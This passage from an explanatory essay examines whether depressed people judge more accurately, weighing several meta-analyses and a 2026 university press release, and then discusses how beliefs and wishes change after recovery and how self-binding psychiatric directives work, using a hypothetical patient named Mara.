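The results are so divided that anyone can find a study that supports depressive realism and another that contradicts it. A meta-analysis combines many studies into one average, giving more weight to the more precise ones. *Depressive realism* (Moore and Fresco, 2012) covered judgments of all kinds. *Les jugements de contingence chez les individus dépressifs et non dépressifs* (Bujold, Henry and colleagues, 2018) covered only judgments of contingency, as in the button-and-light task. *Depression and accuracy of judgment* (Yeung, Lam and Chan, 2026) also covered all kinds of judgment and had by far the most data.

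Studies score accuracy on different scales, so all three meta-analyses convert the results to a standardized effect size. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals in a group typically vary. By the usual benchmarks, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large.

| Meta-analysis | Data | Judgments | Average difference | More accurate group |
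|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and Fresco | 75 studies, 7,305 people | All kinds | 0.07 | Depressed |
| Bujold and colleagues | 16 studies, 1,167 people | Contingency only | 0.14 | Depressed |
| Yeung and colleagues | 130 articles, 33,043 people | All kinds | 0.09 | Nondepressed |

All three effects are tiny. If nondepressed people averaged 50 on a test of judgment, with a standard deviation of 10, an effect of 0.09 would put the depressed average at 49.1. If scores in both groups followed a bell curve, the curves would overlap by about 96%. In randomly chosen pairs of one person from each group, the nondepressed person would have judged better about 52 or 53 times in 100.

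These meta-analyses use different sign conventions. A positive number means that depressed people are more accurate in Bujold and colleagues' paper, but less accurate in Moore and Fresco's and in Yeung and colleagues'. So the effect of 0.09 that Bujold and colleagues quote from the 2012 paper, for contingency tasks, counts in favor of depressive realism, while the 0.09 in the 2026 paper counts against it.

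### The 2012 meta-analysis

Moore and Fresco found an overall effect of −0.07, slightly in favor of depressive realism. Most of this apparent realism came from studies that had no objective standard of accuracy and so could not show who was right. The effect was −0.15 in those studies and −0.03 in studies that had such a standard. With an effect of −0.03, if one depressed and one non-depressed person were picked at random, the depressed person would be the more accurate about 51% of the time.

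The results also depended on how researchers measured depression. The abstract gives an effect of 0.16 for studies that used questionnaires and −0.04 for those that used structured interviews, but it describes the questionnaire studies as more likely to find realism. The 0.16 must be missing its minus sign. A positive effect would mean that depressed people were less accurate, and an overall average of −0.07 could hardly come from two groups of studies averaging 0.16 and −0.04. With the sign restored, the evidence for realism is stronger for dysphoria than for diagnosed depression.

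Both groups also erred on the positive side, by 0.14 in depressed or dysphoric people and 0.29 in the others. *Hope, optimism and delusion* cites these figures as reliable evidence that even people with depression are persistently optimistic. The figures can fairly be read as support for depressive realism, because the depressed or dysphoric group erred less, or as evidence that depressed people aren't realists either, because that group still erred.

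### Judgments of contingency

Bujold and colleagues looked at the kind of task that had produced the strongest support for depressive realism. They found an average effect of 0.14 in favor of depressed people, with a margin of error from 0.03 to 0.26, but results varied widely between studies. One of the strongest results against the hypothesis (0.48 in the opposite direction) came from a 1981 study by Abramson, Alloy and a third researcher. The strongest result in its favor (1.10) came from a 2009 study by Blanco, Matute and Vadillo, who attribute the effect to how often people press the button. Bujold and colleagues could not test that explanation because too few studies had varied the amount of pressing.

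The size of the effect depended on how much control people really had:

| Real contingency (ΔP) | Comparisons | Advantage of the depressed group | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 | 0.22 | 0.09 to 0.36 |
| 0.20 or 0.25 | 9 | 0.32 | −0.13 to 0.77 |
| 0.40 to 0.60 | 54 | 0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| 0.75 or 1 | 7 | −0.30 | −0.63 to 0.03 |

A general reluctance to claim control could produce the results in both the top and bottom rows. The third row is better evidence for realism, since participants in those comparisons can err in either direction. But one 2013 article supplied 36 of the 132 comparisons, most of them at a contingency of 0.50. The analysis also treated comparisons from the same participants as independent, so the real margins of error are probably wider.

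Depressed people had an advantage of 0.22 when someone else was in the room and none when they were alone (−0.05), but the difference was not quite statistically significant. Bujold and colleagues suggest that being seen to lack control threatens nondepressed people's self-esteem, which they protect by overrating their control. In a 1985 study that is not among the 16, Benassi and Mahler found nearly the opposite, with the usual pattern disappearing in front of an observer.

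The abstract also reports that severity of depression made no difference. That conclusion comes from comparing studies that counted people as depressed if they scored at least 10 on the Beck Depression Inventory with studies that used a cutoff of 9. Most participants had only moderate symptoms, so the meta-analysis cannot show whether severe depression changes the result.

Unpublished results may matter too. A standard statistical check for missing studies raised the effect slightly, to 0.20, whereas one would expect it to fall if journals had been rejecting studies that failed to find depressive realism. But Bujold and colleagues left out all unpublished work, and four of the six unpublished manuscripts they mention in their introduction had failed to reproduce the 1979 results.

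### The 2026 meta-analysis and its press release

Yeung and colleagues found a weak overall effect toward depressive distortion. With 33,043 participants, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so the conditions under which each effect appeared are more useful to know. Depressive realism was more likely when people judged control or contingency, when the task required complex analysis, and when the judgment was about themselves. Distortion was more likely in severe clinical depression and on tasks that were simple, were not about the self, or involved ambiguous social information.

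The result for severe depression fits Beck's distinction between mild low moods and clinical depression. Similarly, according to *Depressive delusions*, people with mild low mood sometimes see themselves more accurately than others do, but in severe depression, people's beliefs about themselves grow more negative as their symptoms worsen.

Moore and Fresco's small effect and this small effect in the opposite direction can be reconciled, because an average over a whole literature depends on which tasks psychologists studied. Suppose that depressed people have an advantage of 0.14 on control tasks, as Bujold and colleagues found, and a disadvantage of 0.30 (an invented figure) on all other tasks. The overall average would be 0.07 in depressed people's favor if 85% of studies used control tasks, and 0.09 against them if 48% did.

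Distortion also appeared more often in studies that did not acknowledge depressive realism. One possible explanation is that researchers' expectations influence which tasks they choose and how they analyze the results. But a paper that never mentions depressive realism is also more likely to be about something else, such as recognizing other people's emotions, and depressed people tend to do worse on those tasks. Separating these explanations would require comparing studies that used the same task.

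Lingnan University in Hong Kong, where Hodar Lam works, publicized the paper in June 2026 with a press release, Asia Research News' *Lingnan University joint study shows that a depressive mood may encourage sound judgment*. The release omits that the overall effect was a distortion. It also exaggerates the result of the button-and-light task, claiming that people in a depressive mood "understood that they had absolutely no control". Bujold and colleagues warn against this reading, because depressed people could overestimate their control, just a little less than others do. In Venkatesh and colleagues' study, depressed patients rated their control well above zero.

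The rest of the release is more careful than its headline. Lam distinguishes a passing low mood from clinical depression and warns against treating low mood as an advantage. According to the release, people with severe symptoms were worse at reading others' emotions and behavior, but those with mild or moderate symptoms were not.

### Accuracy about oneself

In the same release, Lam says that people in a depressive mood can appraise their own situation and abilities more objectively. This seems to conflict with the evidence that depressed people underrate their performance. *Postdecision Evidence Integration and Depressive Symptoms* describes experiments in which people estimated how many answers they had got right after a task. Depressed patients were about twice as likely as healthy people to estimate a score lower than they could expect from blind guessing. Such low estimates are hard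 to call realistic, although the article describes the evidence on confidence as mixed overall.

Part of the conflict comes from the term "self-referent". The press release applies it both to evaluating one's own performance and to judging one's influence over an outcome. The button-and-light task falls in the second category, so an advantage there would not show that Mara is right about her work.

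Some judgments also belong in more than one category. "Does she like me?" is about oneself, but it also requires reading another person from ambiguous signs, so the 2026 findings support opposite predictions about it. *Depressive Symptoms and Self-Esteem as Moderators of Metaperceptions of Social Rejection* reports a study in which people who had just met talked and then judged how much the others liked them. Those with more depressive symptoms were more biased toward expecting dislike but less biased toward assuming that the other person's feelings matched their own.

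A personal judgment with a real outcome is a better test of accuracy about oneself. For its imaginary internship, *Biased belief priors versus biased belief updating* compared the gloomier students' low expectations with how often others actually chose them as partners. Actual popularity did not explain those expectations, so the gloomier students had not noticed something that the others had missed. Across all the students, popularity and expectations were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.06).

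The result also depends on how optimistic the comparison group is. Suppose depressed employees underrate their work by 6 points. If their healthy colleagues overrate theirs by 10, the depressed employees are more accurate, even though they still underrate themselves, and a researcher will report depressive realism. If the colleagues overrate theirs by only 2, the same researcher will report distortion, though the depressed employees' error is the same.

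Averages can also make a group look more accurate than its members. In *Time Perception and Depressive Realism*, people with few depressive symptoms overestimated the length of time intervals by 13% on average, while people with many symptoms underestimated it by 4%. The article calls this a striking realism effect. But the margin of error for the second group ran from 17% too short to 9% too long, so its true average error could have been as large as the first group's. Large overestimates and underestimates within the second group may also have canceled out.

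### From a group average to one person

If we take the overall effect of 0.09 at face value, about 54% of depressed people judge less accurately than the average nondepressed person, compared with 50% of nondepressed people. So if we knew only that Mara was depressed, we could put the chance that she judges less accurately than that average at 54%, provided that her judgments resemble the ones psychologists have studied. Even with the larger effect for buttons that do nothing, only 59% of depressed people would judge more accurately than the average nondepressed person.

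Almost any direct evidence about Mara would matter more than knowing that she is depressed. Suppose someone compares her ratings of ten of her own reports with ratings from colleagues who don't know who wrote them, and a poor match is four times as likely if she is a below-average judge as if she is an above-average one. A poor match would then raise the chance that she is below average from 50% to 80% if we ignore her depression, and from 54% to 82% if we take it into account.

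The average effect is therefore not a good reason to dismiss Mara's view of her work or to defer to it. Lam advises people to respond to someone's distress with empathy before urging her to think positively or rationally, because her perceptions could be right. That advice is reasonable even though the overall effect was a distortion, because the effect is so small that a depressed person is nearly as likely to be right as anyone else. Distortion is more likely in severe depression, so there is more reason to check what a severely depressed person believes, but her beliefs still have to be checked against the facts of her own case.

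These comparisons are also between different people, so they can't show how much one person's judgment changes when she becomes depressed. The depressed group might have judged slightly worse before anyone in it fell ill. Or depression might improve some people's judgment and badly impair others', with little change in the average. To find out what an episode does to Mara's view of herself, researchers would have to assess people like her before, during and after an episode.

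## What changes when people recover

Researchers rarely manage to study people before a first episode of depression, since nobody knows who is about to have one. They usually test patients before and after treatment, or compare depressed people with others who have recovered. The first method follows the same people, but researchers can mistake the effects of practice at the test or the passage of time for an effect of recovery. The second, like the meta-analyses, compares different people. Both methods give some idea of which parts of Mara's outlook would disappear with the episode.

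### Goals and ideals

*Depressed people are not less motivated by personal goals* (Dickson, Moberly and Kinderman, 2011) compared 23 people in a depressive episode with 26 who had never had one. Participants had 90 seconds to list things they wanted to achieve and another 90 to list things they wanted to avoid. They then rated how important each goal was, how likely the outcome was and how much control they had over it. Although depression saps energy and interest, the depressed group listed as many goals as the others and rated them just as important. But they were less hopeful of achieving what they wanted and felt less in control.

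When asked why they would or would not achieve their most important aims, people who had never been depressed thought of more reasons for success than for failure (4.5 against 3.7 on average), while the depressed group thought of about as many of each (4.3 and 4.2).

A study that small could easily miss a moderate difference. *Goal Fluency, Pessimism and Disengagement in Depression* (Dickson, Moberly and colleagues, 2016) therefore repeated the exercise with 42 patients starting therapy and 51 people with no history of depression. The table gives both studies' average ratings for things people wanted to achieve, on a scale of 1 to 7 in the first study and 1 to 9 in the second.

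| | 2011, never depressed | 2011, depressed | 2016, never depressed | 2016, depressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of goals | 6.5 | 6.8 | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| Importance | 5.8 | 5.9 | 7.4 | 7.7 |
| Likelihood of success | 5.5 | 4.9 | 7.3 | 6.2 |

The two studies found different results for the number of goals. Sample size alone may not explain this, because the depressed group in 2011 listed slightly more goals than the others. In 2016 the patients did the task in a clinic and nearly all the others did it at home, which could affect how many goals come to mind. The studies found similar results for how important the goals were and how pessimistic people were about reaching them. If that pattern holds for Mara, anyone working out what she would want could keep most of her present goals and correct only her estimate of her chances of reaching them. But the 2016 study excluded people with current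 suicidal thoughts, so its findings may not apply to someone who says she would rather not exist.

An importance rating also doesn't measure how much joy a person expects from a goal or how specific the goal is. Anderson, Clayton McClure and colleagues (2026) report in *The effects of episodic simulation on the cognitive and emotional expectancies* that people with more depressive symptoms expect less joy from reaching their goals. Mara could rate a promotion as important and still expect to feel nothing when she got it. Depressed people's goals can also be vaguer, as the title of *Reduced Specificity of Personal Goals and Explanations for Goal Attainment* indicates, and "be a better friend" is harder to act on than "call Ana on Sunday".

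Anderson and colleagues also tried to change what 187 students expected of their goals. Some spent about seven minutes picturing good events, either achieving their own goals or something unrelated, while others pictured neutral scenes or searched for rotated letters. Among students with many depressive symptoms, picturing either kind of good event raised their sense of control over their goals, but not their estimate of success. Nothing about the goals had changed in those seven minutes, so a depressed person's sense of control can evidently rise without her learning anything new about how much control she has.

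In the 2016 study, depressed people said they found it easier than others to let go of goals they could not reach, and harder to take up new ones. But *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes*, which pooled data from 9,027 people on this point, found that those who let go more easily had slightly less depression (a correlation of −0.14). Both findings could be right if letting go helps people whose goals really are out of reach, while depressed people also give up on some goals they could reach. If Mara stopped seeking a promotion she could have had, she would report letting go of an unattainable goal, and her questionnaire answers would not reveal the mistake.

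#### Ideals after an episode

Fairbrother and Moretti (1998), in *Sociotropy, Autonomy, and Self-Discrepancy*, measured the gap between the actual and the ideal self in 28 depressed people, 20 who had recovered and 20 who had no psychiatric disorder. The gap was largest in the depressed group, smaller in the recovered group and smallest in the group with no disorder, though the last two groups did not reliably differ.

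Vergara-Lopez and Roberts (2012), in *Self-Discrepancies Among Individuals with a History of Depression*, examined what remains after recovery. They asked 43 students with a past episode of depression and 40 without one to list seven traits they hoped to have, seven they felt they ought to have and seven they feared having. Students with more current symptoms placed themselves further from their ideals, but their symptoms were not reliably related to how important they considered those ideals. Students with a past episode placed themselves about as close to their ideals as the others did and attached the same importance to them.

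This suggests that depression mainly changes how people see themselves rather than their ideals, but the evidence is indirect. Participants rated the ideals' importance at about 6.5 out of 7 on average, which left little room for a depressed person to rate them higher. The ratings also don't measure how strictly people hold themselves to their ideals. Mara might care equally about being hardworking whether she is well or ill, but demand twelve-hour days of herself only when she is ill.

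Students with a past episode saw a clearly stronger resemblance between themselves and the person they feared becoming. They scored 25.0 on a scale from 7 to 49, and the others scored 19.4. They also thought they were more likely to become that person. Vergara-Lopez and Roberts had removed feared traits that were themselves symptoms of depression, such as being worthless, and the difference remained when they adjusted for current symptoms. So recovery may not give Mara the self-image of someone who has never been depressed. The study compared the students at only one time, so it cannot show whether the fear came before the first episode or resulted from it.

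Ideals can also change without a change in mood. In 2008 Crane and colleagues studied people with a history of suicidal depression, most of whom had already recovered, and found that mindfulness-based therapy brought them closer to their ideals. Those who moved closer tended to have adopted more workable ideals. For a person like Kovacs and Beck's historian, whose standard was to make every hour count, therapy might change a standard that recovery alone would leave in place.

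### Beliefs about oneself and the future

People with more depressive symptoms tend to be less confident, but this might be because people with low confidence are more prone to depression. If so, treating their symptoms would not raise their confidence. In *An observational treatment study of metacognition in anxious-depression*, Fox, Lee and colleagues (2023) followed 649 people through four weeks of internet-based cognitive behavioral therapy. At the start and end, participants judged which of two sunflowers had more seeds and rated their confidence from 1 (guessing) to 6 (certain). A staircase procedure adjusted the difficulty to keep everyone at about 71% correct.

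Average confidence rose from 3.78 to 3.95 as symptoms fell, and people whose symptoms improved more tended to gain more confidence. But the correlation was only −0.12, so differences in symptom change accounted for about 1.4% of the differences in confidence change. If Mara's symptoms improved more than the average patient's, there would be about a 54% chance that her confidence would also rise more than average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

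It is also unclear how much of the rise came from recovery. Confidence rose by 0.30 points in 82 people who were starting antidepressants and by 0.11 in 88 people who received no treatment, but the changes in the three groups did not differ reliably. The untreated people had no current mental health problem, so depressed people on a waiting list would have made a better comparison. People who spent more time on the therapy program also did not gain more confidence. Fox and colleagues conclude that confidence varies with a person's current state. Their data support a small link between the two, but they do not show that treatment caused the rise or that people's later confidence was more accurate.

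Controlled trials give better evidence that treatment itself changes how people see themselves. *The impact of interventions for depression on self-perceptions in young people* (Dean, Lester and colleagues, 2025) pooled 20 such trials with 2,041 participants aged 11 to 24. Compared with control groups, treatment improved self-perception by 0.33 standard deviations and reduced depression by 0.30. But trials that reduced depression more did not reliably improve self-perception more. Twenty trials are too few to rule out a connection, and a pattern across trials can differ from the pattern within one person. Still, Mara's symptoms and her low opinion of herself may not improve at the same time. Someone waiting for her to recover before asking what she wants could find her sleeping and working normally but still convinced that she is bad at her job.

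#### Forecasts after psilocybin

In *More Realistic Forecasting of Future Life Events After Psilocybin for Treatment-Resistant Depression* (2018), Lyons and Carhart-Harris gave two doses of psilocybin, the psychedelic compound in some mushrooms, to 15 patients whom other treatments had not helped. Before treatment and a week after the second dose, the patients made 30-day forecasts like those in Strunk and colleagues' study. Fifteen healthy people did the same without the drug. The table shows the results for good events, assuming that half of the 20 events on each list were good.

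| | Predicted | Happened |
|---|---|---|
| Patients before treatment | 29% | 46% |
| Patients after treatment | 44% | 38% |
| Healthy group, first list | 57% | 56% |
| Healthy group, second list | 57% | 55% |

The patients' pessimism about good events disappeared, and those whose symptoms improved most tended to lose most of their overall pessimism. By these figures, the patients may even have become slightly too hopeful. Their forecasts of bad events hardly changed, going from 23% to 25%, although only about 14% of those events happened each time.

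The evidence that the patients' forecasts became more accurate is weak, although the paper's title describes them as more realistic. The patients' accuracy score rose from 0.71 to 0.76, with a margin of error that included no change. The reported *p* value of 0.042 fits a one-sided test, but the paper describes a two-sided test, which would give about 0.08. Before treatment, the patients were already about as accurate as the healthy group, who scored 0.72. As in the example of the pessimist and the optimist who predicted job interviews, a person can lose a bias without their individual predictions becoming more accurate.

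There was no placebo, everyone knew who had taken the drug, and no group of depressed patients went without it. The passage of time or the hope of getting better could have changed the forecasts. A later trial with a placebo, *Psilocybin-assisted therapy for treatment-resistant major depressive disorder in a public healthcare setting*, randomized 60 patients and found a large reduction in symptoms. This makes an effect on mood more credible, but the evidence for a change in forecasts still comes from only 15 people, many of whom may not have recovered. In *Psilocybin with psychological support for treatment-resistant depression*, a follow-up of 20 patients who took the same two doses, only four were in remission after five weeks, meaning their symptoms had nearly gone.

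#### A new bias after ketamine

Treatment can also introduce a bias. Bottemanne, Morlaas and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Early Ketamine Effects on Belief-Updating Biases*, gave the belief-updating task to 26 patients before and after infusions of ketamine, an anesthetic that can relieve depression within hours. Before treatment, the patients' learning rates, roughly the fraction of an error they corrected, were similar for good news (0.53) and bad news (0.49). Four hours after the first infusion, the rate for good news had barely changed (0.51), but the rate for bad news had dropped to 0.36. At these rates, a patient who had underestimated a risk by 20 points would raise her estimate by about 10 points before the infusion and by about 7 afterward.

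The patients had therefore become more like the healthy people in Hobbs and colleagues' study, who responded more strongly to good news than to bad. The study of patients had no placebo, and the task's scoring problems apply here too. But if the result is right, Mara might be happier when well but worse at taking in warnings, and a procedure that adopted an improved patient's way of learning would discount some true information about risks.

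### Wishes about medical treatment

Doctors sometimes have to decide whether a depressed patient's refusal of life-sustaining treatment is a settled wish or an effect of the illness. In 1994 Linda Ganzini and colleagues asked 43 depressed elderly inpatients which of these treatments they would want, both in their current health and if they became seriously ill in other ways. They asked again after treating the depression. Most did not want noticeably more treatment than before.

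About a quarter did, and these patients had been more severely depressed and more hopeless at the start, and more likely to overestimate the risks of medical treatment and underestimate its benefits. Ganzini and colleagues advised severely depressed patients, especially hopeless ones, to wait until they had recovered before writing instructions about their future care, but thought that treating mild or moderate depression would seldom change a patient's wishes.

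Eggar and colleagues (2002) asked elderly patients about resuscitation before and after treatment for depression. Again most kept to their original answer, and those who changed mostly moved toward accepting resuscitation. Both studies were small and used hypothetical emergencies, but they are still evidence against assuming that a depressed person's refusal would vanish with the depression. An old woman may refuse resuscitation because she dreads a long decline in a nursing home, and she may dread it just as much when she is well.

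The patients who changed their minds in Ganzini's study had misjudged the treatments. Some of them might have changed their answers while still depressed if a doctor had explained the risks and benefits in a way they could believe. For them, more knowledge might make a model of the well self unnecessary. The study cannot show how many such patients there were, because it did not try to correct their beliefs separately from their mood.

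### The wish to die

Suicidal thoughts often come and go with depression. In people who were suicidal in an earlier episode, the return of other symptoms can easily bring the thoughts back, as Barnhofer, Crane and colleagues (2015) explain in *Mindfulness-Based Cognitive Therapy (MBCT) Reduces the Association Between Depressive Symptoms*. Among the patients they studied, mindfulness training weakened the link between symptoms and suicidal thinking, compared with teaching about depression or usual care alone. A person can therefore learn to have a low mood without the wish to die that used to accompany it.

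In 1978 Richard Seiden traced 515 people who had been stopped from attempting suicide, on average more than 25 years earlier. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. Owens, Horrocks and House (2002) reviewed 90 studies of people who had harmed themselves and found that between 0.5% and 2% died by suicide within a year, and more than 5% after nine years. A larger review by Carroll, Metcalfe and Gunnell (2014) found that 1.6% died by suicide within a year and 3.9% within five years.

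These rates are far higher than in the general population, and a suicidal crisis calls for prompt help. Even at these rates, the great majority of people who survive a crisis do not later die by suicide. Someone who concluded from a single crisis that a person had a fixed wish to die, and so expected her to die by suicide, would usually be wrong.

The studies are limited evidence of what people want, for two reasons. Some of the people in the reviews had harmed themselves without intending to die, and many may not have been depressed. Researchers can also follow up only those who lived. Bostwick and colleagues (2016) corrected for this by starting from each person's first suicide attempt that came to medical or official attention, including fatal attempts. Of 1,490 people, 81 died by suicide, 48 of them at the first attempt. Studies of survivors leave out people who die at their first attempt,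 and there is no way to learn whether they would have changed their minds.

Some people who survive a suicide attempt are not immediately glad to be alive, contrary to popular belief. Henriques and colleagues (2005) asked 393 people who had recently attempted suicide how they felt about having survived. Some were glad, others had mixed feelings, and others wished they had died. Those who wished they had died were about two and a half times as likely as the rest to die by suicide in the following years, so people who regret surviving need particular care. The participants answered soon after the attempt, so their answers do not show how they felt once they had recovered.

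Mara says she would rather not exist. These studies make it likely that this wish will weaken or pass, but they don't show how she would regard it afterward. She might see it as a symptom, an understandable response to misery, or a view she still partly holds.

### The odds of recovery

When a depressed person is likely to recover soon, people can wait and ask her what she wants instead of guessing what she would want if she were well. Many episodes end fairly quickly. Spijker and colleagues (2002) followed 250 people in the Dutch general population who had begun a new episode. Half had recovered within three months and about three-quarters within a year, but nearly a fifth were still depressed after two years.

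Patients who seek treatment tend to do worse. The best-known figures for them come from STAR*D, a large American study in which outpatients with depression could try up to four treatments, moving to the next if they did not get better. In 2006 its investigators reported that 67% would reach remission. The table shows how they calculated this, starting from a hypothetical 1,000 patients.

| Treatment | Patients starting | Remission rate | Patients in remission |
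|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 36.8% | 368 |
| Second | 632 | 30.6% | 193 |
| Third | 439 | 13.7% | 60 |
| Fourth | 379 | 13.0% | 49 |

The total is 670, or 67%, but this calculation assumes that nobody drops out. In fact 3,671 patients started the first treatment, 1,439 the second, 390 the third and 123 the fourth. Applying the same remission rates to those numbers gives about 1,860 remissions, or 51% of the patients who began.

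Pigott and colleagues reanalyzed the data in 2023 and arrived at a recovery rate of 35%. They used the clinician-rated scale specified in the study's plan, whereas the published summary had used a questionnaire, and they excluded patients who had not met the plan's entry requirements. The original investigators replied that the reanalysis had excluded many people who got better. The choice of scale and how to count patients remain in dispute. However, 67% is not the share of patients who actually recovered, since the original investigators called it a theoretical rate.

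Remission often does not last. Among STAR*D patients who entered the follow-up in remission, about a third of those who had needed one treatment relapsed within a year, as did about half of those who had needed four. Long-term outcomes vary. Eaton and colleagues (2008) identified 92 people in Baltimore who had a first episode of depression during a 23-year study. About half recovered and had no further episode, about 15% never had a year free of depression, and the rest recovered but became depressed again.

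Nobody can yet predict with much confidence which of these courses a particular patient will follow. Chekroud and colleagues (2016) used STAR*D records to train a computer model to predict who would reach remission on a first antidepressant. It was right about 65% of the time in those records and about 60% of the time in patients from another trial, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This uncertainty is a practical problem for laws that require a doctor to find a patient's condition irremediable.

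Mara's forecast that "Nothing will improve" is far too pessimistic if this is her first episode and she has had no treatment. If three treatments have failed, a low estimate of the fourth's chance of success is realistic, although a later one may still help her and some episodes end without treatment.

### When a changed mind shows an error

Suppose Mara recovers and no longer wants what she wanted during the episode. Her change of mind does not show that she was wrong before and is right now. If the later view were correct simply because it came after treatment, then a relapse that brought back the old view would show that she had been mistaken while she was well.

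A patient's situation may have changed along with her mood. If she declines resuscitation while every day is miserable and accepts it once she enjoys her days again, she may have judged her life correctly both times. The treatment may also have altered how she handles evidence. Four hours after treatment, ketamine patients responded less to bad news, though they had learned nothing in that time that made bad news less reliable. Patients who start treatment when they feel worst will, on average, feel somewhat better later even without it, so the treatment may not have caused the change.

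Showing that the earlier view was mistaken requires identifying a specific error. To check Mara's belief about her job, someone would compare both of her opinions with the work she did at the time. If she had refused medical treatment, they would ask whether she had misunderstood the risks and whether correcting that changes her answer. If she had the facts right and only the weight she gave them has changed, it's impossible to tell from any record which weighting was better, and anyone who prefers the later one needs a further reason.

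Many depressed people are convinced that they will always feel as they do now, and recovery can directly refute this belief. When Mara enjoys a meal or looks forward to a weekend, she has proof that it was false. If she wished not to exist because she was certain the misery would never end, her wish was based on a mistake, and someone could have told her the odds of recovery while she was still ill.

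## Which state people say speaks for them

If Mara's priorities change when she recovers and neither set rests on a factual mistake, her own opinion about which set speaks for her might decide between them. Many people with recurring mood disorders have been well and ill several times, and some have firm views about which state others should listen to. They have expressed these views in instructions to their doctors, surveys and interviews, and a few have published defences of how they saw things when depressed.

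### Self-binding directives

A self-binding directive is a document in which someone who is well asks doctors to treat her in a future episode even if she refuses at the time. It is also called a Ulysses contract, after the hero who told his crew to tie him to the mast while the Sirens sang and ignore any order to release him. Potthoff, Finke and colleagues (2022) explain in *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* that, unlike an ordinary psychiatric advance directive, a self-binding directive cannot be revoked by the person in the circumstances she wrote it for.

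Dutch law has provided for self-binding directives since 2008 (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, 2023). In England and Wales they are only requests. The Mental Health Act 2025 requires health bodies to help people record their choices about future psychiatric care (under *Help and information for patients*), but most of the Act has no starting date yet, according to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act resources*.

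Proposals differ on when a directive should take effect. In *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, Gergel and Owen propose letting doctors overrule the patient only once she has lost decision-making capacity, the ability to understand, appreciate, reason about and express a choice. Other proposals would let doctors overrule her while she still has capacity.

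The best evidence of what patients think comes from people with bipolar disorder, who have periods of mania (high energy, little sleep and often reckless behavior) as well as depression. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analyzed survey answers from 932 people on a British charity's mailing list. The question was whether it is a good idea to state in advance that others should follow your care plan even if you reject it once you are ill. Of the respondents, 77% said yes, 10% said no and 13% were undecided.

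Gergel and colleagues then studied the reasons that 565 of these people gave in writing. Support in this smaller group was 82%, but undecided people had seldom given reasons, so 77% is the better estimate. Many of the 565 gave more than one reason.

| Reason or concern | Supporters (463) | Undecided (37) | Opponents (65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness distorts my thinking | 89% | 22% | 12% |
| Practical benefits, such as earlier treatment | 13% | 5% | 2% |
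| My thinking is still valid when I am ill | 2% | 14% | 40% |
| Threat to rights or self-respect | under 1% | 19% | 40% |
| Problems with writing or applying the plan | 14% | 97% | 51% |

One supporter described coming out of episodes deeply grateful to be alive. When she fell ill again, the suicidal thoughts returned and she was convinced that "they are my true desires". She wanted doctors to follow her earlier plan anyway. An opponent of this kind of reasoning said that what a person feels in a crisis is valid at the time and so might temporarily invalidate the plan. Others worried that they might change their minds while well and forget to update the document.

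Among those who gave reasons, 36% of supporters had been detained under mental health law, compared with 25% of opponents. *Why have I not been told about this?*, which reports the full survey, also found more interest in self-binding among people who had experienced compulsory treatment and among those who trusted mental health services.

The 77% figure still needs caution. Only about 6% of the people on the mailing list completed the survey, and they were probably more interested in planning ahead than the rest. The question began with the statement that some people think the idea is a good one. It also didn't specify that the plan would be a request for treatment. A person could use such a plan to insist on staying at home, and one person opposed the idea because hospital might by then be the safer place.

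### A plan that its author disowned

*Ulysses looks back* (Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues, 2026), the first case report of a self-binding directive in use, follows a woman with bipolar disorder before, during and after an episode. Jessica (not her real name) was about to start a new job and wanted prompt treatment if she became manic again, including a compulsory hospital stay if necessary. She said professionals should follow the plan even if she contradicted it when ill, because it was "me being my best friend".

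Her plan also took some account of what she would want when manic. She knew she would then care more about not gaining weight than about calming down, and would stop taking a drug that made her gain weight. So she advised doctors against that drug and named others she was more likely to accept.

When Jessica became manic, she at first agreed with the plan. As her symptoms grew worse, she rejected it, saying that she had written it while depressed and that her present wishes should count instead. Her mood had been low for part of the drafting, and her clinicians had postponed a meeting because of it. She could still make decisions about her care then, but she had trouble imagining recovery or a range of possible outcomes. She finished the plan after her mood had lifted, and a psychiatrist recorded that she had capacity.

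Doctors detained her in hospital. Almost a year later, after recovering, she said that they had been right to put her earlier wishes first, though she asked that police attend such assessments only when necessary. (Of at least 13 professionals who dealt with her during the crisis, only two used the document.)

Stephenson and colleagues connect Jessica's case to the "thank you" theory, which justifies compulsory treatment if a patient who needs it loses capacity, regains it and approves afterward. Approval after treatment is weak evidence by itself, since the treatment may have changed what the patient cares about. Jessica had also asked for it beforehand, which makes that explanation less likely in her case. But she gave both approvals while well, and she objected only when the plan was about to be used against her wishes. Her consistency when well does not refute critics of these directives,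 who say that nothing entitles a person at one time to rule over the same person at another.

### How far this carries over to depression

Most supporters in the British survey described a clear switch from sound to distorted thinking. That description fits severe mania better than it fits many depressive episodes. Jessica's low mood narrowed what she could imagine, but she could still decide, so a directive that requires a loss of capacity would not have applied to her then. Someone in a first episode also hasn't seen her own wishes change and change back, which is the experience supporters drew on.

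The survey is still relevant to depression, since people with bipolar disorder have depressive episodes too. Eight supporters wanted a directive to reduce the risk of suicide. One opponent valued her manias and did not want doctors to treat them, but said that she was most destructive when severely depressed. She might have accepted a directive that covered only depression. The results are therefore reasonable evidence about people who refuse help during severe, recurring episodes, but much weaker evidence about someone like Mara, who may have no such history and can argue her case.

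If Mara had signed a directive while well, her doctors could point to her own decision. If she has not, the approval of 77% of other people is no substitute for hers. People who sign a directive are also only choosing a treatment for a crisis, not agreeing that others may work out all their wishes by imagining what they would want if they were well.

### Feeling like oneself

People interviewed about antidepressants differ widely on which state is really theirs. In *The Importance of Feeling Authentic on Antidepressants*, Browne (2018) draws on her interviews with 37 women who had depression or bipolar disorder. Some felt that medication made them feel like themselves again. Others felt better but no longer like themselves, and stopped taking it for that reason. A third group felt they had been themselves all along, whether depressed or well, medicated or not.

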